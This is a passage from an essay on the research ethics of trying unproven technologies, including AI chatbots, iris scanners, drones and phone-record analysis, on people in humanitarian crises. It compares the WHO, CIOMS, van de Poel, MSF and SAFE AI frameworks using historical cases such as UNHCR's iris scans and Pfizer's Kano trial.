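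That ladder reflects the duty to collect and share data. Mastroleo and colleagues write that it would be irresponsible not to learn from an unproven treatment just because patients are receiving it outside a trial. Those in charge must publicly register each emergency protocol, including the consent forms, and send follow-up information to regulators and ethics committees.

Emergency use also carries a duty to move to a trial when one becomes possible. WHO regards MEURI as a bridge to research, so its use should be temporary. Each protocol must state when, or at what milestones, emergency use will end and the intervention will either enter a research protocol, ideally a randomised trial, or be replaced by proven care.

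WHO wrote the framework mainly for drugs and biological products such as antibodies. It does not currently cover diagnostic tools, and devices may need special consideration, so an AI triage system falls outside its intended scope. But most of the criteria would apply well to such a system. Benchmarks, simulations and earlier shadow running would take the place of laboratory and animal data. The transition plan would name a date by which the agency must start a proper evaluation or switch the system off. The third criterion would be the hardest to satisfy, because shadow running is research and can often begin as soon as the software is installed. An agency facing lasting scarcity could not use the framework without a declared emergency.

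### Whether monitored emergency use is itself research

MEURI sits awkwardly between care and research. The bioethics network Epidemic Ethics (2022) observes that MEURI is officially a non-research activity, although its main aim is research-based because it is meant to benefit people by accumulating evidence.

Schaefer (2024), in *If it walks like a duck…*, argues that MEURI is research because it is partly intended to gather data systematically, is structured like a study, and requires the kind of oversight that studies get. He concludes that doctors and health authorities should use the existing rules for research where MEURI would be practicable, and that they need something simpler than MEURI where research is impracticable. He suggests that clinical ethics committees, which advise on patient care, could oversee unproven treatments and help doctors act in a patient's best interests when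 the evidence is weak.

Those on WHO's side reply that research and emergency use have different primary aims. Mastroleo and colleagues define a research intervention as one used primarily to generate knowledge, whereas emergency use aims primarily to benefit its recipients or the population. Data from emergency use may reveal a danger or an early sign of benefit, but emergency use isn't designed to measure cause and effect as a trial is. Mastroleo and colleagues still require ethical review, because they hold that emergency use resembles research closely enough to need the same kind of scrutiny.

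Much of this dispute is about whether practice must aim "primarily" or "solely" at patients' well-being. Schaefer is right by the Belmont definition, which uses "solely", because a programme with a built-in duty to generate evidence has a second aim.

The classification also affects whether a weak design rules out a deployment. A design that cannot answer its question is a reason to forbid research, but the expected benefit to patients can still justify emergency use. A company with an unproven AI system and no good plan for evaluating it would therefore much prefer to call its deployment emergency use. Schaefer's position removes that temptation when a proper study is feasible. WHO's position has an advantage when a study is not feasible, since it keeps the duty to record and share what happens. Both positions require independent review of the plan, and neither allows the use of an unproven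 treatment merely because there is an emergency.

### Three AI deployments

To see how these tests apply to real AI projects, suppose that after an earthquake, a company gives a relief agency free use of its medical chatbot. It keeps the conversations and uses them to improve a version it sells to hospitals abroad.

The company might say that it has built a better product but discovered nothing. The definition in the CIOMS guidelines gives this defence some support, since generalisable knowledge must be something that scientific methods can corroborate, and a retrained model is not obviously that. But if the company's engineers compare two versions and conclude that one gives fewer dangerous answers, that conclusion is a finding, and the company will rely on it when selling to hospitals. If such comparisons were planned, the deployment is research, but fixing a fault for the same earthquake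 survivors who reported it is ordinary maintenance.

If this project is research, it violates Guideline 2, because the knowledge mainly benefits hospitals abroad. It also violates Guideline 20, because the engineers could probably have learned much of it from patients outside a disaster. Under Guideline 22, on digital data, researchers should also tell people how they intend to use their data and what privacy risks remain, and give them a genuine chance to object. Deleting names is not enough, because a few other details can identify someone. A survivor who refuses must still be able to get medical advice, or the chance to object is not genuine.

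Whether a deployment is research depends on what the agency planned, although many people would judge by whether it publishes the results. If an agency pilots an AI assistant for nurses in a camp, intending from the start to learn whether such assistants work and to tell others, the pilot is research from its first day and needs review before then. If the assistant was introduced only as a service and a nurse later writes up an unexpected problem from ordinary records, the service does not become research in retrospect, but using the records may need approval. Publication is a poor test because WHO requires doctors to share data from emergency use even though it does not classify that use as research. A publication test would also let an agency avoid review by not publishing its failures.

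It is also unclear who the research subjects are in this pilot. CIOMS gives the example of a trial that assigns whole clinics to different interventions to test new infection-control procedures for staff. The staff are subjects, but patients aren't if researchers use only aggregate figures on infections. An AI assistant that recommends which patient a nurse should see first affects each patient's care much more directly. Treating only the nurses as subjects would leave out the patients, who bear most of the risk.

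In the third project, an agency monitors its own service by counting wrong answers and complaints so that it can correct the chatbot for the people now using it. This is not research under the guidelines, because the agency is trying to run this service well, not to learn something for use elsewhere. Requiring a full ethics application every time someone counts complaints would discourage agencies from counting them. But if headquarters uses the complaints to decide whether to launch the chatbot in another country, or if staff start giving different camps different versions to see which does better, the purpose has changed and the agency needs a committee's opinion before it goes further.

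*A systematic literature review of the ethics of conducting research* (Bruno and Haar, 2020), which covers humanitarian crises, used a broader definition of research that included any data collection, even monitoring and evaluation. That was sensible for finding relevant articles, but it would make a poor rule for ethics review because it would put a tally of broken water pumps in the same category as a drug trial.

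The third project also exposes a weakness in the research view, which makes protection depend on whether the operator wants to learn. An untested chatbot is just as dangerous when nobody is studying it. Yet an agency that deploys one and keeps no records would escape the rules, while a more careful agency would have to apply for approval. MEURI avoids this result because an unproven intervention triggers review whether or not the operator wants to learn from it. A defender of the research view should therefore also require independent review when an operator exposes people to serious risk from a system without good evidence that it is safe, even if the operator doesn't plan to produce knowledge for use elsewhere.

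### How studies escape review

Many projects that meet these tests never reach a committee. Mastroleo and colleagues warn against labelling emergency use as "quality improvement", "observational research" or "compassionate use" to evade justification, oversight, consent and monitoring. They blame both negligence and intent. The distinction matters because quality improvement is a real activity, in which a hospital or agency tries to make its own service better, and a team can honestly believe that its AI pilot is only that.

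Calling a project quality improvement can keep it out of review because the team that wants to go ahead usually chooses the label. CIOMS tries to prevent this in Guideline 23, which requires researchers to submit all proposals for health-related research to a committee that determines whether they qualify for review. But the rule covers only proposals for research, so a team that thinks of its project as quality improvement never asks the committee whether that label is correct.

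Ethics review is slow, which gives teams another reason to prefer the label. The review process was the most common theme in the 52 articles that Bruno and Haar examined, appearing in 21 of them. They describe the traditional process as impractical in an emergency. Mastroleo and colleagues acknowledge that many poorer countries also lack the capacity to oversee even everyday research. An agency that does everything right may find that no committee can answer in time, or that no one on the committee understands the software.

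Companies can often avoid ethics review whatever they call their work. US federal rules on human subjects mainly cover research that the government conducts or funds, and separate rules cover trials of products such as drugs and medical devices. A firm that studies its own general-purpose chatbot with its own money may fall under neither. Facebook's 2012 news-feed experiment was outside the federal research rules for this reason. Companies also have reasons to keep results private, and if they never publish, no journal editor will ask them about ethics approval.

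A company's study may also have a commercial purpose. CIOMS condemns "seeding trials", which drug companies run mainly to get the enrolled doctors used to prescribing their products. The research question is a pretext, so the study has no social value to justify its risks. A free AI pilot in a refugee camp could be similar if its main results are publicity and an agency that depends on the software. One sign would be that nobody specified beforehand what result would count as failure.

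Aid agencies can require ethics review of AI projects without waiting for new laws. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical aid organisation, has its own ethics review board, which shows that an agency can have a committee that understands emergencies. Smaller agencies could share one. Such a board could decide before launch whether each AI project counts as research, instead of leaving that decision to the team running it. Companies usually need an agency's help to reach people in a camp, so the agency can make review a condition of access even when no law requires it.

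## The view that people in crisis should not be a test population

Some scholars who study aid doubt the research view that a test in a crisis can go ahead once a competent committee has approved it. They ask why agencies and companies so often try new technology on refugees and epidemic patients, who have the least power to refuse or complain. They call the use of untested technologies on people who receive aid "humanitarian experimentation". Their main cases involve eye scanners, phone records and drones rather than chatbots, but their objection also applies to AI because it is about the choice of people.

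### Managing risk and introducing it

In *Do no harm*, Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald (2017) distinguish managing risk from introducing it. A nurse who gives a well-tested vaccine in a war zone is managing risks that the war created, such as closed roads and power cuts. An agency that tries an unproven method there adds a new risk. Sandvik and her colleagues think the word "innovation" hides this difference. In a post on an ICRC blog, they write that humanitarian innovation is often "human experimentation without accountability".

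The distinction is harder to apply to AI than to vaccines. A vaccine that works in one city will usually work in the next, but a language model that does well in standard Arabic may do badly in a Sudanese dialect. An agency could therefore introduce a risk while sincerely believing it was using a proven tool.

*Do no harm* sorts the possible harms under three headings, which cover harm to the people receiving aid and harm to the agencies:

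- **Distribution of harm.** A system that shares out relief also shares out harm. It favours the people its designers had in mind and exposes everyone to dangers of its own. In Kenya, network failures in a biometric system delayed or cancelled food distributions in refugee camps. (Biometrics identify people by their bodies, for example by fingerprints or eyes.)
- **Resource scarcity.** Money and staff that go into a new tool are not available for anything else. A tool can therefore do harm even if it works, because something simpler would have helped more.
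- **Legal liability and reputational damage.** Agencies may break privacy or research laws without realising it. They also depend on people's trust, and an agency that loses it may be unable to work.

On this view, a technology can also harm people when it works. In Kenya's Dadaab camps, the biometric system compared refugees' data with Kenyan voters' data. The better such a system works, the more useful it is to a government that wants to control refugees.

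Cargo drone trials illustrate these concerns. Matternet, a drone start-up, flew blood samples from clinics to hospitals in Lesotho. In Malawi, it spent one week adjusting its drones to the area, including densely populated parts, and held its first official test launch the next week. In Papua New Guinea, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) tried Matternet's drones for tuberculosis care and lost two of six prototypes, although the flights saved time. A falling drone can injure someone, and a lost blood sample leaves a patient without a diagnosis and exposes personal data.

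Drone companies needed flight hours and had little access to civil airspace in rich countries. The founder of the drone company Zipline predicted that success in saving lives would "rapidly increase the adoption of this kind of technology in the US". Companies therefore had a reason to fly in Africa that was unrelated to patients' needs. This doesn't show that African patients lost out, because they also gain if their blood tests arrive sooner.

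### Iris scans for returning Afghans

In 2002, UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, was helping Afghans in Pakistan go home. Each person received $5 to $30 for transport, along with household supplies and wheat. Some people came back to claim again, and staff tried to catch them by interviewing families, checking photographs and remembering faces.

UNHCR's *Afghan "recyclers" under scrutiny of new technology* (2002) describes a month-long test of iris recognition that the agency began that autumn at a centre near Peshawar. Software turned a photograph of each person's iris into a code and compared it with every stored code. A match meant the person had been there before and would get nothing. The scan was compulsory for everyone over 16 and cost about $2 a person. One staff member, relieved that she no longer had to rely on memory, said "the machine can't make a mistake".

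Nobody had used the technology in the field before or knew how it would cope with heat, dust and a database of this size. The trial registered about 15,000 refugees and rejected some 200, according to Government Technology, and UNHCR judged it effective enough to expand. UNHCR's *Iris testing of returning Afghans passes 200,000 mark* (2003) reports that about 202,000 people had been checked and about 1,000 repeat claimants found, and UNHCR wrote that the technology had "performed flawlessly". By then the minimum age was six, because adults had been taking children on repeated trips to claim more aid.

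These figures cannot support that claim, because the records show the same rejection whether the person had claimed before or was wrongly matched. UNHCR did confirm some early matches. Further checks showed that the two people caught on the first day had already received aid, and a woman caught on the second day admitted to eight visits. But to measure the error rate, UNHCR would have had to check a large sample of the rejections by another method.

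The risk of a wrongful rejection also grew as the database did. Let *p* be the chance that a new scan wrongly matches any one stored scan, and *N* the number of stored scans. The chance that an honest newcomer is wrongly rejected is then

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx Np$$

Suppose that *p*, the chance that the system wrongly matches scans from two different people, is one in a billion. With 200,000 scans stored, the system would wrongly reject one honest newcomer in 5,000, and with four million stored, one in 250. In total, it would have wrongly rejected about 20 people by the time it held 200,000 scans, and about 8,000 by four million. The real value of *p* may have been far lower, but the risk would still grow with the database, so a good result in the first year could not guarantee a good result later.

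The most serious fault was in a feature meant to protect refugees. UNHCR stored iris codes without names to prevent misuse. Jacobsen and Steinacker (2021), in *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age*, explain that this left a wrongly rejected person with no way to prove that the stored iris belonged to someone else. Staff could not override the system's decision either. Nobody discovered the problem for fifteen years, and by 2021 the database held well over four million images. Steinacker had been in charge of registration and biometrics at UNHCR for several years.

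Nobody knows how many families the scanner wrongly turned away, if any. It may have been fairer than relying on the memories of tired staff, who had already turned away hundreds of thousands of people. But UNHCR could have found out by running the scanner alongside the old checks for a month, without acting on its results, and investigating the cases where the two disagreed.

UNHCR never used the anonymous design again, and its newer systems link each image to a person so that staff can check a disputed match. That is an improvement, but it creates a different danger. According to DIIS, a Danish research institute, sensitive data on Rohingya refugees reportedly reached the government they had fled. When a bidder for UNHCR's new system asked in 2013 whether the agency planned to exchange biometric data with partners, UNHCR replied that this was "not relevant", as Jacobsen recounts in *Political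 Violence and Humanitarian Technology*.

Jacobsen also makes a broader accusation in *Making design safe for citizens* (2010), where she argues that the repatriation programme was a humanitarian experiment in which the agency's use of the scanners exposed technical failures and helped correct them. In *Do no harm*, she and her co-authors add that the refugees were in a sense providing safety, in the form of tested technology, to citizens elsewhere. This view has some historical support, since UNHCR's success stories encouraged others to adopt biometrics. But the history doesn't show that anyone chose the Afghans for this purpose, and UNHCR had an obvious reason of its own to use the scanners, which was to stop paying the same people twice.

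### Phone records and Ebola

Many experts wanted to use mobile phone records during the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014. A call detail record shows when someone made a call or sent a text and which tower carried it. With millions of these records, an analyst can estimate how many people travel between two towns.

Wesolowski, Buckee and colleagues (2014), in *Containing the Ebola Outbreak*, called the value of mobile phone data in an emergency "undeniable". They wanted to predict where the virus would spread next so that health workers could prepare, and thought that counts of trips between places would often be enough. Earlier studies had used phone records to track displacement after the Haiti earthquake and to plan malaria control. But the researchers had no records from the countries where Ebola was spreading. They built their first models from data on Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal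 and Kenya, and warned that these did not account for changes in people's behaviour since the outbreak began.

The Economist's *Waiting on hold* (2014) complained that mobile phone records were proving hard to access. According to *Do no harm*, some organisations wanted individual records for contact tracing, which means finding everyone an infected person may have infected. Nobody had tested digital contact tracing for Ebola or any other disease.

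The method was also a poor fit for Ebola, which spreads through contact with an infected person's bodily fluids. Wesolowski and colleagues estimated that one tower covers an area hundreds of metres across in a city and several kilometres across elsewhere. Two phones on the same tower might belong to a patient and a nurse, or to two people who never met. Researchers could have found this problem by calculation, without using any real phone records.

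*Cell Phones ≠ Self and Other Problems with Big Data*, a study from Sierra Leone, concludes that tracking contagious people by phone "did not work" and that such experiments can delay an urgent response. *Do no harm* similarly concludes that phone records could not fix poor coordination, which was largely a political problem. Health ministries did not control the response, and organisations worked from conflicting data. McDonald had earlier made the legal case in *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster* (2016). In *Do no harm*, he and his co-authors write that aid organisations "likely" obtained records illegally, and they consider the waste of scarce resources a worse harm than the loss of privacy.

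The critics are right about contact tracing, but their case against phone data in general is weaker. *Population mobility reductions associated with travel restrictions during the Ebola epidemic* used anonymous phone records from Sierra Leone to measure travel during a three-day national lockdown in March 2015, and found a large fall. Such records give a government a fairly good way to check whether people are obeying a lockdown, but they can't show whether it prevented any infections.

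The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, also ran a project in 2015 with records from Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone. It reported that the data could reveal movement across borders, which Wesolowski and colleagues had listed as a gap the year before. The technology could therefore be useful for some purposes, but its promoters had offered it for several very different ones. Any agency considering AI for the next epidemic should ask for evidence about the particular use it has in mind.

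### The Kano trial

Medical researchers have also run tests in emergencies, and one case helps explain why people distrust companies' assurances. In 1996, a meningitis epidemic in Nigeria killed at least 12,000 people in six months, according to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer ran a trial on about 200 sick children at a hospital in the city of Kano. About half received trovafloxacin (brand name Trovan), an experimental antibiotic, and the others received ceftriaxone, an established one.

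Eleven of the children died, five in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group. The families blamed Trovan for the deaths in its group. They blamed the other six on the dose of ceftriaxone, which they said Pfizer had deliberately set low to make Trovan look better. They also said that other children were left paralysed, blind or brain-damaged, and that nobody followed them up. The ABA Journal reported that Pfizer attributed the deaths and injuries to meningitis. PharmaTimes' *Pfizer settles Trovan lawsuit in Nigeria with $75 million deal* reports the company's claim that Trovan had helped save lives and was "at least as effective" as the best treatment at the hospital.

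The number of deaths alone could not establish whether Trovan helped or harmed the children. With 100 children in each group, five deaths on Trovan and six on ceftriaxone are consistent with Trovan preventing about seven deaths per hundred or causing about five. If the ceftriaxone dose was too low, similar results in the two groups would also be weak evidence that Trovan works. The dispute over the dose is therefore about validity as well as ethics, because a weak comparison treatment harms the children who get it and makes the results less informative.

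Kano State also said that Pfizer had neither government authorisation nor the consent of the children's guardians, according to JURIST's *Pfizer finalizes settlement with Nigeria state in drug testing lawsuit* (2009). Pfizer has always maintained that it had both. A briefing by the law firm Weil (2009) describes a letter from the Nigerian government and the hospital that the US drug regulator relied on when it allowed the use of Trovan in Kano. The families' American lawsuit alleged that paperwork for the regulator had been doctored.

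In July 2009, 13 years after the trial, Kano State settled with Pfizer for $75 million. The state had demanded $2.75 billion, and Pfizer admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement provided up to $35 million for the trial's participants, $30 million for health projects chosen by the state, and $10 million for the state's legal costs. It did not establish whether the parents had consented or whether the dose was adequate.

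The Kano trial should trouble anyone who hopes to protect people by classifying tests as research, because it was openly research. It had a comparison group and a regulator's permission, and the company says it had consent. The trial also weakens the common defence that people in an emergency would otherwise get nothing, because MSF was treating children in the same hospital with an approved antibiotic regimen. MSF says there was no earlier medical evidence that Trovan could work against meningitis.

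### When the experiment is part of the infrastructure

The families in Kano could identify the trial they were objecting to. Mirca Madianou, a media scholar who has studied aid for ten years, thinks people cannot identify many newer experiments. *Surreptitious experimentation* (Madianou, 2024) argues that people don't notice a trial when an agency builds it into a system they use every day.

Her main example is Building Blocks, a World Food Programme system that pays out aid using biometrics and blockchain, a type of shared digital ledger. *The biometric assemblage* (2019) describes a Syrian refugee in Jordan who buys groceries by scanning his iris at the shop. The scan checks his identity against a UNHCR database and releases the payment.

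Building Blocks began in 2017 as a pilot with 10,000 people, grew to 106,000 refugees in Jordan, and passed a million users in Jordan and Bangladesh in 2021. During the pilot it was the only way to receive aid, so nobody could opt out. To a man buying groceries, it was simply how people paid. Madianou quotes someone from the aid sector as saying that "the problem begins when not all people understand that they participate in an experiment".

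Continuous software updates make this worse. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and a refugee who uses it the next morning will see the same icon. The pilot then has no clear beginning or end at which anyone could ask for consent or decide whether to stop.

But Madianou uses "experiment" very broadly. She writes that surreptitious experimentation no longer aims to learn but to intervene and control people. If so, it isn't research by the usual definition, and research rules wouldn't cover it. That gives agencies a reason to mark the start and end of every trial and tell people about it, whatever they call it. A record of when the software changed would also help agencies, which cannot otherwise tell whether a rise in complaints came from the update or from the crisis.

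Madianou connects these practices to technocolonialism, her term for how digital technology in aid renews colonial relations of dependence. Liz's *IrisGuard, the World Food Programme, and the UN Refugee Agency* applies the term to refugee iris scans. *Do no harm* recounts that British colonial officials in Bengal used fingerprints to stop pensioners from collecting the same payment twice. UNHCR scanned Afghans' eyes for much the same reason.

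A shared history doesn't prove that a present system is unjust, and many governments check the identity of their own pensioners. The comparison is most useful for asking how much control people have over such a system. The Afghan refugee had no way to appeal or to vote against the minister responsible, both of which a pensioner in a democracy can do.

In a related argument, Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, holds that states use borders as testing grounds for surveillance and automated decisions because migrants have few rights there and officials have wide discretion. The Afghan scans also took place in a border region, but an aid agency is there to help the people it scans. A border force decides who may enter, so the person being tested may gain nothing even if the technology works perfectly.

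### Never, or not first

These criticisms can support two conclusions. The strong one is that nobody should ever test a technology on people in crisis. The moderate one is that nobody should test a technology on them first, test it on them secretly, or choose them as subjects mainly to benefit other people.

Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald hold the moderate view. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they ask for a framework for human experimentation with new technologies, parallel to the one in medicine, and not for a ban. They suggest tougher purchasing rules, common measures of success, and research centres that can test whether new tools would work in unstable places. In *Do no harm*, they also want agencies to measure each project against the principles of humanitarian work:

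- **Do no harm:** the agency must assess the possible damage and show evidence of benefit.
- **Humanity:** it must compare the tool with other ways of relieving suffering, and give people a real means of holding it to account.
- **Neutrality and impartiality:** it must be open about how it chose the tool and whom the tool will favour.
- **Independence:** it must find out who stands to gain economically, politically or militarily.

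One part of this view puts the burden of proof on the agency, while accepting that it is difficult to prove an untested tool harmless. Taken literally, this rule would block almost every new tool, since some of the proof can only come from use. The rule is more workable if the evidence required depends on how much damage the tool could do. A program that sorts an agency's invoices would then need much less evidence than one that decides who gets food aid.

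The main reply to the strong version of this view is that banning tests would not keep untested tools away from people in crisis. They would be exposed to the same errors, but nobody would count the errors, as happens when pregnant women take medicines that were not tested in pregnancy.

The critics answer that this reasoning gives too much weight to the harm of doing nothing. An agency with money for a new tool could spend it on something known to work, so the fair comparison is with the best alternative, as it was in Kano. They also point out that "fail fast", the technology industry's advice to learn from quick mistakes, suits the people who make the mistakes better than the people harmed by them. They want evidence too, and object that agencies often deploy tools without it and then fail to collect it.

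This answer defends the moderate view well, but not the strong one. If a tool is going to be used in a crisis, somebody has to check it there at some point, and a complete ban would prevent that. It would also rule out tests that affected people had asked for. Displaced people might reasonably want someone to check whether a translation tool translates their language correctly before a doctor relies on it.

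The moderate view has practical consequences. "Not first" would have required testing the Afghan scanners on a large group of people who could appeal, such as volunteers at an airport, before refugees' money depended on the scanners. That test would not have reproduced all the dust and heat, but it might well have exposed the missing appeal process, because travellers who were wrongly stopped would have complained. "Not secretly" would require Building Blocks to tell refugees that they were in a pilot and offer them another way to get food. "Not for others' gain" would have required drone companies to show that African clinics needed drones more than other help, but the companies could still have sold the technology in America later.

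The moderate view, that people in crisis should not be the first to use a tool, is less clear when the tool is made for them. For example, the first users of a translator for a language that only a displaced community speaks have to be people in crisis. Supporters of this view can still require that developers fix every fault they could have found elsewhere, and that the first users know they are the first and can get help without the tool.

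## The view that such testing is acceptable under set conditions

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel (2015) argues that some effects of a technology appear only once people are using it, so whoever introduces one is experimenting on society, whether they mean to or not. Critics of humanitarian experimentation use the word "experiment" as an accusation, but van de Poel applies it to new technology in general. The open question is how to run such experiments responsibly, and van de Poel, two aid organisations and the European Union have each set conditions for this.

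### Technology as an experiment on society

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people haven't operated it enough to judge its benefits and risks from experience. A new bridge of a familiar design isn't experimental. Nuclear power has been in use for more than fifty years, but storing its waste, which must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years, is arguably still experimental. By the same reasoning, a language model with a billion users can be experimental when people use it to get directions during a flood, in a language that was rare in its training data.

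The research view leaves a loophole for agencies that deploy an untested chatbot and keep no records. Under van de Poel's definition, these agencies are also experimenting, but badly.

He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it is often too entrenched to change. An aid agency could face this dilemma within a year of introducing a chatbot. In the first month, it could easily switch the chatbot off but would know little about its faults. A year later, it could know many of the faults but find the chatbot hard to switch off because it no longer employs the hotline staff whom the chatbot replaced.

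Better forecasting helps only up to a point, and van de Poel warns that it can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots that copy themselves until they consume the planet. He prefers to introduce a technology in small steps and correct it along the way, an idea he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom. This works only if the steps can be undone. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article about biofuels, treats this reversibility as part of what "experiment" means, since people can cancel, adjust or withdraw from an experiment.

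Van de Poel thinks informed consent is too narrow a condition. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, and if all of them must agree, one person can veto a large benefit to the rest. The facts people need in order to consent may also not be known yet. He therefore went back to the principles behind consent, which are to avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and be just. He sorted the articles of the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US rules on human subjects under these four principles, then rewrote the articles for technology. The table groups the resulting sixteen conditions by purpose and keeps his numbering.

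| Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Learning | (1) Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks and benefits first. (2) Monitor data and risks, and protect privacy. (5) Scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more. (9) Divide responsibilities clearly. |
| Limiting harm | (3) Be able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment. (4) Contain risks as far as reasonably possible. (6) Stay flexible and avoid lock-in. (7) Do not undermine resilience. (16) Make harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it. |
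| Giving people a say | (10) Inform the subjects. (11) Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. (12) Let subjects influence the experiment. (13) Let them withdraw. |
| Worth and fairness | (8) Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits. (14) Leave vulnerable people out, give them extra protection, or make sure they particularly benefit. (15) Distribute hazards and benefits fairly. |

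Medical codes require benefits to outweigh risks. Van de Poel asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit, because nobody can weigh benefits against risks when some of the risks are unknown. He also replaces individual consent with approval by a democratic body, and sets conditions on influence, withdrawal and fairness to prevent a majority from sacrificing a few people. A town loses some of its resilience, or capacity to cope with surprises, if a chatbot becomes the only way to find a doctor.

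The conditions are weaker on evidence. Medical codes require sound scientific methods. Van de Poel replaces this requirement with a clear division of responsibilities, because a new technology has no single trained experimenter and he expects people to learn by trial and error instead of testing hypotheses. An agency could therefore meet all sixteen conditions without finding out whether its chatbot helped anyone. The *Editors' Overview* of a journal issue on the subject summarises a contribution by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who insists on separating scientific experiments from other observations. His distinction matters here because a deployment can meet van de Poel's conditions for a responsible experiment and still be a poor scientific one.

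### One chatbot from first pilot to shutdown

Suppose a flood displaces 100,000 people, and an agency wants a chatbot to tell them where to find clinics, clean water and shelter. Four in ten calls to its hotline go unanswered, so the agency has reasonable grounds to expect some benefit from the chatbot (condition 8).

Staff test the chatbot on old hotline questions and then run it silently alongside the hotline for a week before any displaced person uses it (1). The agency names one person who is responsible for the chatbot and another who can switch it off (9). The agency also decides that children travelling alone will always reach a human (14). It takes the plan to the district council, the nearest elected body that is still working (11).

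The pilot covers 200 adults at one site, and staff check every reply (5). The chatbot passes all questions about symptoms to a nurse (4). Users see a message saying that the service is on trial and may be wrong (10), and the hotline stays open so that nobody has to use the chatbot (13). A week later, staff phone a sample of users, with their permission, to ask whether they reached a clinic and what they found there (2), which the chatbot's logs could not show.

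The trial can also affect people who stay out of it. If the chatbot sends 500 people to a clinic with room for 60, a woman who has never used the chatbot will wait all day too. The agency would miss her if it surveyed only users, so it also has to ask the clinics what has changed.

The agency then expands to 2,000 users and later to 20,000, waiting each time for the results of the previous step. A users' committee sees the error counts every month and can demand changes (12). The agency also compares the chatbot's users with the people the flood displaced. Few older women use the chatbot, so the hotline hires more staff who speak their language (15). The agency keeps its list of clinics in a format that any supplier's software can read (6), and it doesn't lay off the hotline staff (7).

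In the fourth month, a second flood closes a clinic, and the chatbot keeps sending people there for two days. The agency suspends all answers about clinics (3), messages everyone who received the wrong address and pays for their wasted journeys (16), though no payment can make up for a child reaching a doctor two days late. Two of the conditions also conflict, because the agency can warn people only if it has kept their phone numbers, which puts their privacy at risk.

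When most people have gone home, the agency announces a closing date, deletes the conversations, publishes what went wrong and gives its list of clinics to the health ministry. Van de Poel sets no separate condition for closing down, beyond making someone responsible for it. Closure deserves more attention, because a chatbot that nobody maintains will keep giving out outdated addresses.

### Médecins Sans Frontières: innovation and research

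Sheather, Jobanputra and colleagues (2016) wrote *A Médecins Sans Frontières Ethics Framework for Humanitarian Innovation* for MSF's own staff to use, whereas Van de Poel wrote about society at large. They regard innovation as an ethical obligation because old solutions will not always solve new problems, and they worry that a full research review of every new idea would stifle it.

They draw the line by who and what a project involves. A project with human participants, or with those people's data, is medical research and goes to MSF's Ethics Review Board. Other projects may still affect patients, so the innovators assess them by working through six steps:

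1. Identify the problem, including its social and political causes, and the expected benefit.
2. Respect people's dignity, including their privacy and culture.
3. Involve the people who will use the innovation from the start.
4. Weigh the likely harms and benefits, and reduce the harms.
5. Make sure that people who will not benefit do not bear the risks.
6. Plan an evaluation that can support a decision about wider use, and make sure that the people the project is meant to help can get the innovation afterwards.

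Sheather and colleagues applied the framework to three finished projects. Repairing old boreholes in Niger raised no significant ethical concerns. In Sierra Leone, motorbike drivers mapped villages during the Ebola epidemic, which exposed them to infection and to attack by frightened residents. MSF briefed them daily on hygiene and told them never to argue if a village asked them to leave. The drones in Papua New Guinea carried no real tuberculosis samples during the pilot and flew over unpopulated areas, but nobody collected data systematically. Sheather and colleagues concluded that they had too little information to judge whether MSF had managed the ethical issues. They found gaps in the evaluation of all three projects, which suggests that evaluation, the framework's sixth step, is the easiest for enthusiastic teams to skip.

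MSF's dividing line is easier to apply to AI than a test of intention. A chatbot that records people's questions uses their data, so it should go to the Board even if its makers consider it a service. Software that forecasts how much chlorine a clinic needs can go through the six steps. The line works less well for a program that plans ambulance routes without any patient data, because its errors could kill someone and the innovators would be judging their own work. Sheather and colleagues recommend bringing in the Board when there is a conflict of interest, but the innovators would have to notice the conflict themselves.

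### SAFE AI

SAFE AI (Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI) deals specifically with AI in aid. CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, developed it with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory, and the British government paid for it. *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) set out version 1.1 in May. Version 1.2 replaced it in August, and CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page describes the same four stages and three risk tiers.

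The tier determines how much work an agency must do. Tier 1 covers internal, advisory uses with easily reversible results, such as summarising notes, and the May version allows a day or two for the work. Tier 2 covers systems that influence operational decisions under human oversight, and the work takes one to two weeks. Tier 3 covers systems that directly affect people's access to aid, protection or information, as the flood chatbot does. Tier 3 has no fixed timetable, and the agency must design the system with the community. A team that is unsure must choose the higher tier.

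Each project goes through problem definition, design, development, and deployment with monitoring, with a decision at each stage on whether it may continue. The team must first describe the problem in plain language without mentioning AI, and deciding to solve it without AI counts as a good result. Before launch, a body separate from the project team must approve the system. *SAFE AI Framework*, by McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, also calls for contracts that let the agency audit the system and require the supplier to announce changes to the model. Any such change reopens the assessment. This would address much of Madianou's worry about overnight updates, if agencies keep to it.

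The May version gives communities "rights to consultation and veto", so in principle they can stop a project. But a veto is of little use to people who fear losing their rations if they use it. McElhinney and colleagues say fieldwork in Kenya's Kakuma camp and Kalobeyei settlement confirmed that sham participation comes from the imbalance of power between aid agencies and refugees, not from refugees' ignorance of AI. They consider consultation meaningful only if it can end in a decision not to use AI.

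They call such a decision "responsible refusal". An agency should pause, redesign or stop if any of these conditions applies and it cannot fix it:

- Affected people have no clear way to challenge the system or get a remedy.
- Nobody is clearly responsible for its decisions or has the authority to stop it.
- It reuses old data in ways that people would not expect.
- It heavily affects people who cannot opt out, for example because they depend on aid.
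- It replaces human judgement that the work needs.
- The main reason for using it is urgency, cost or donors' expectations, without clear evidence that it will improve people's lives.

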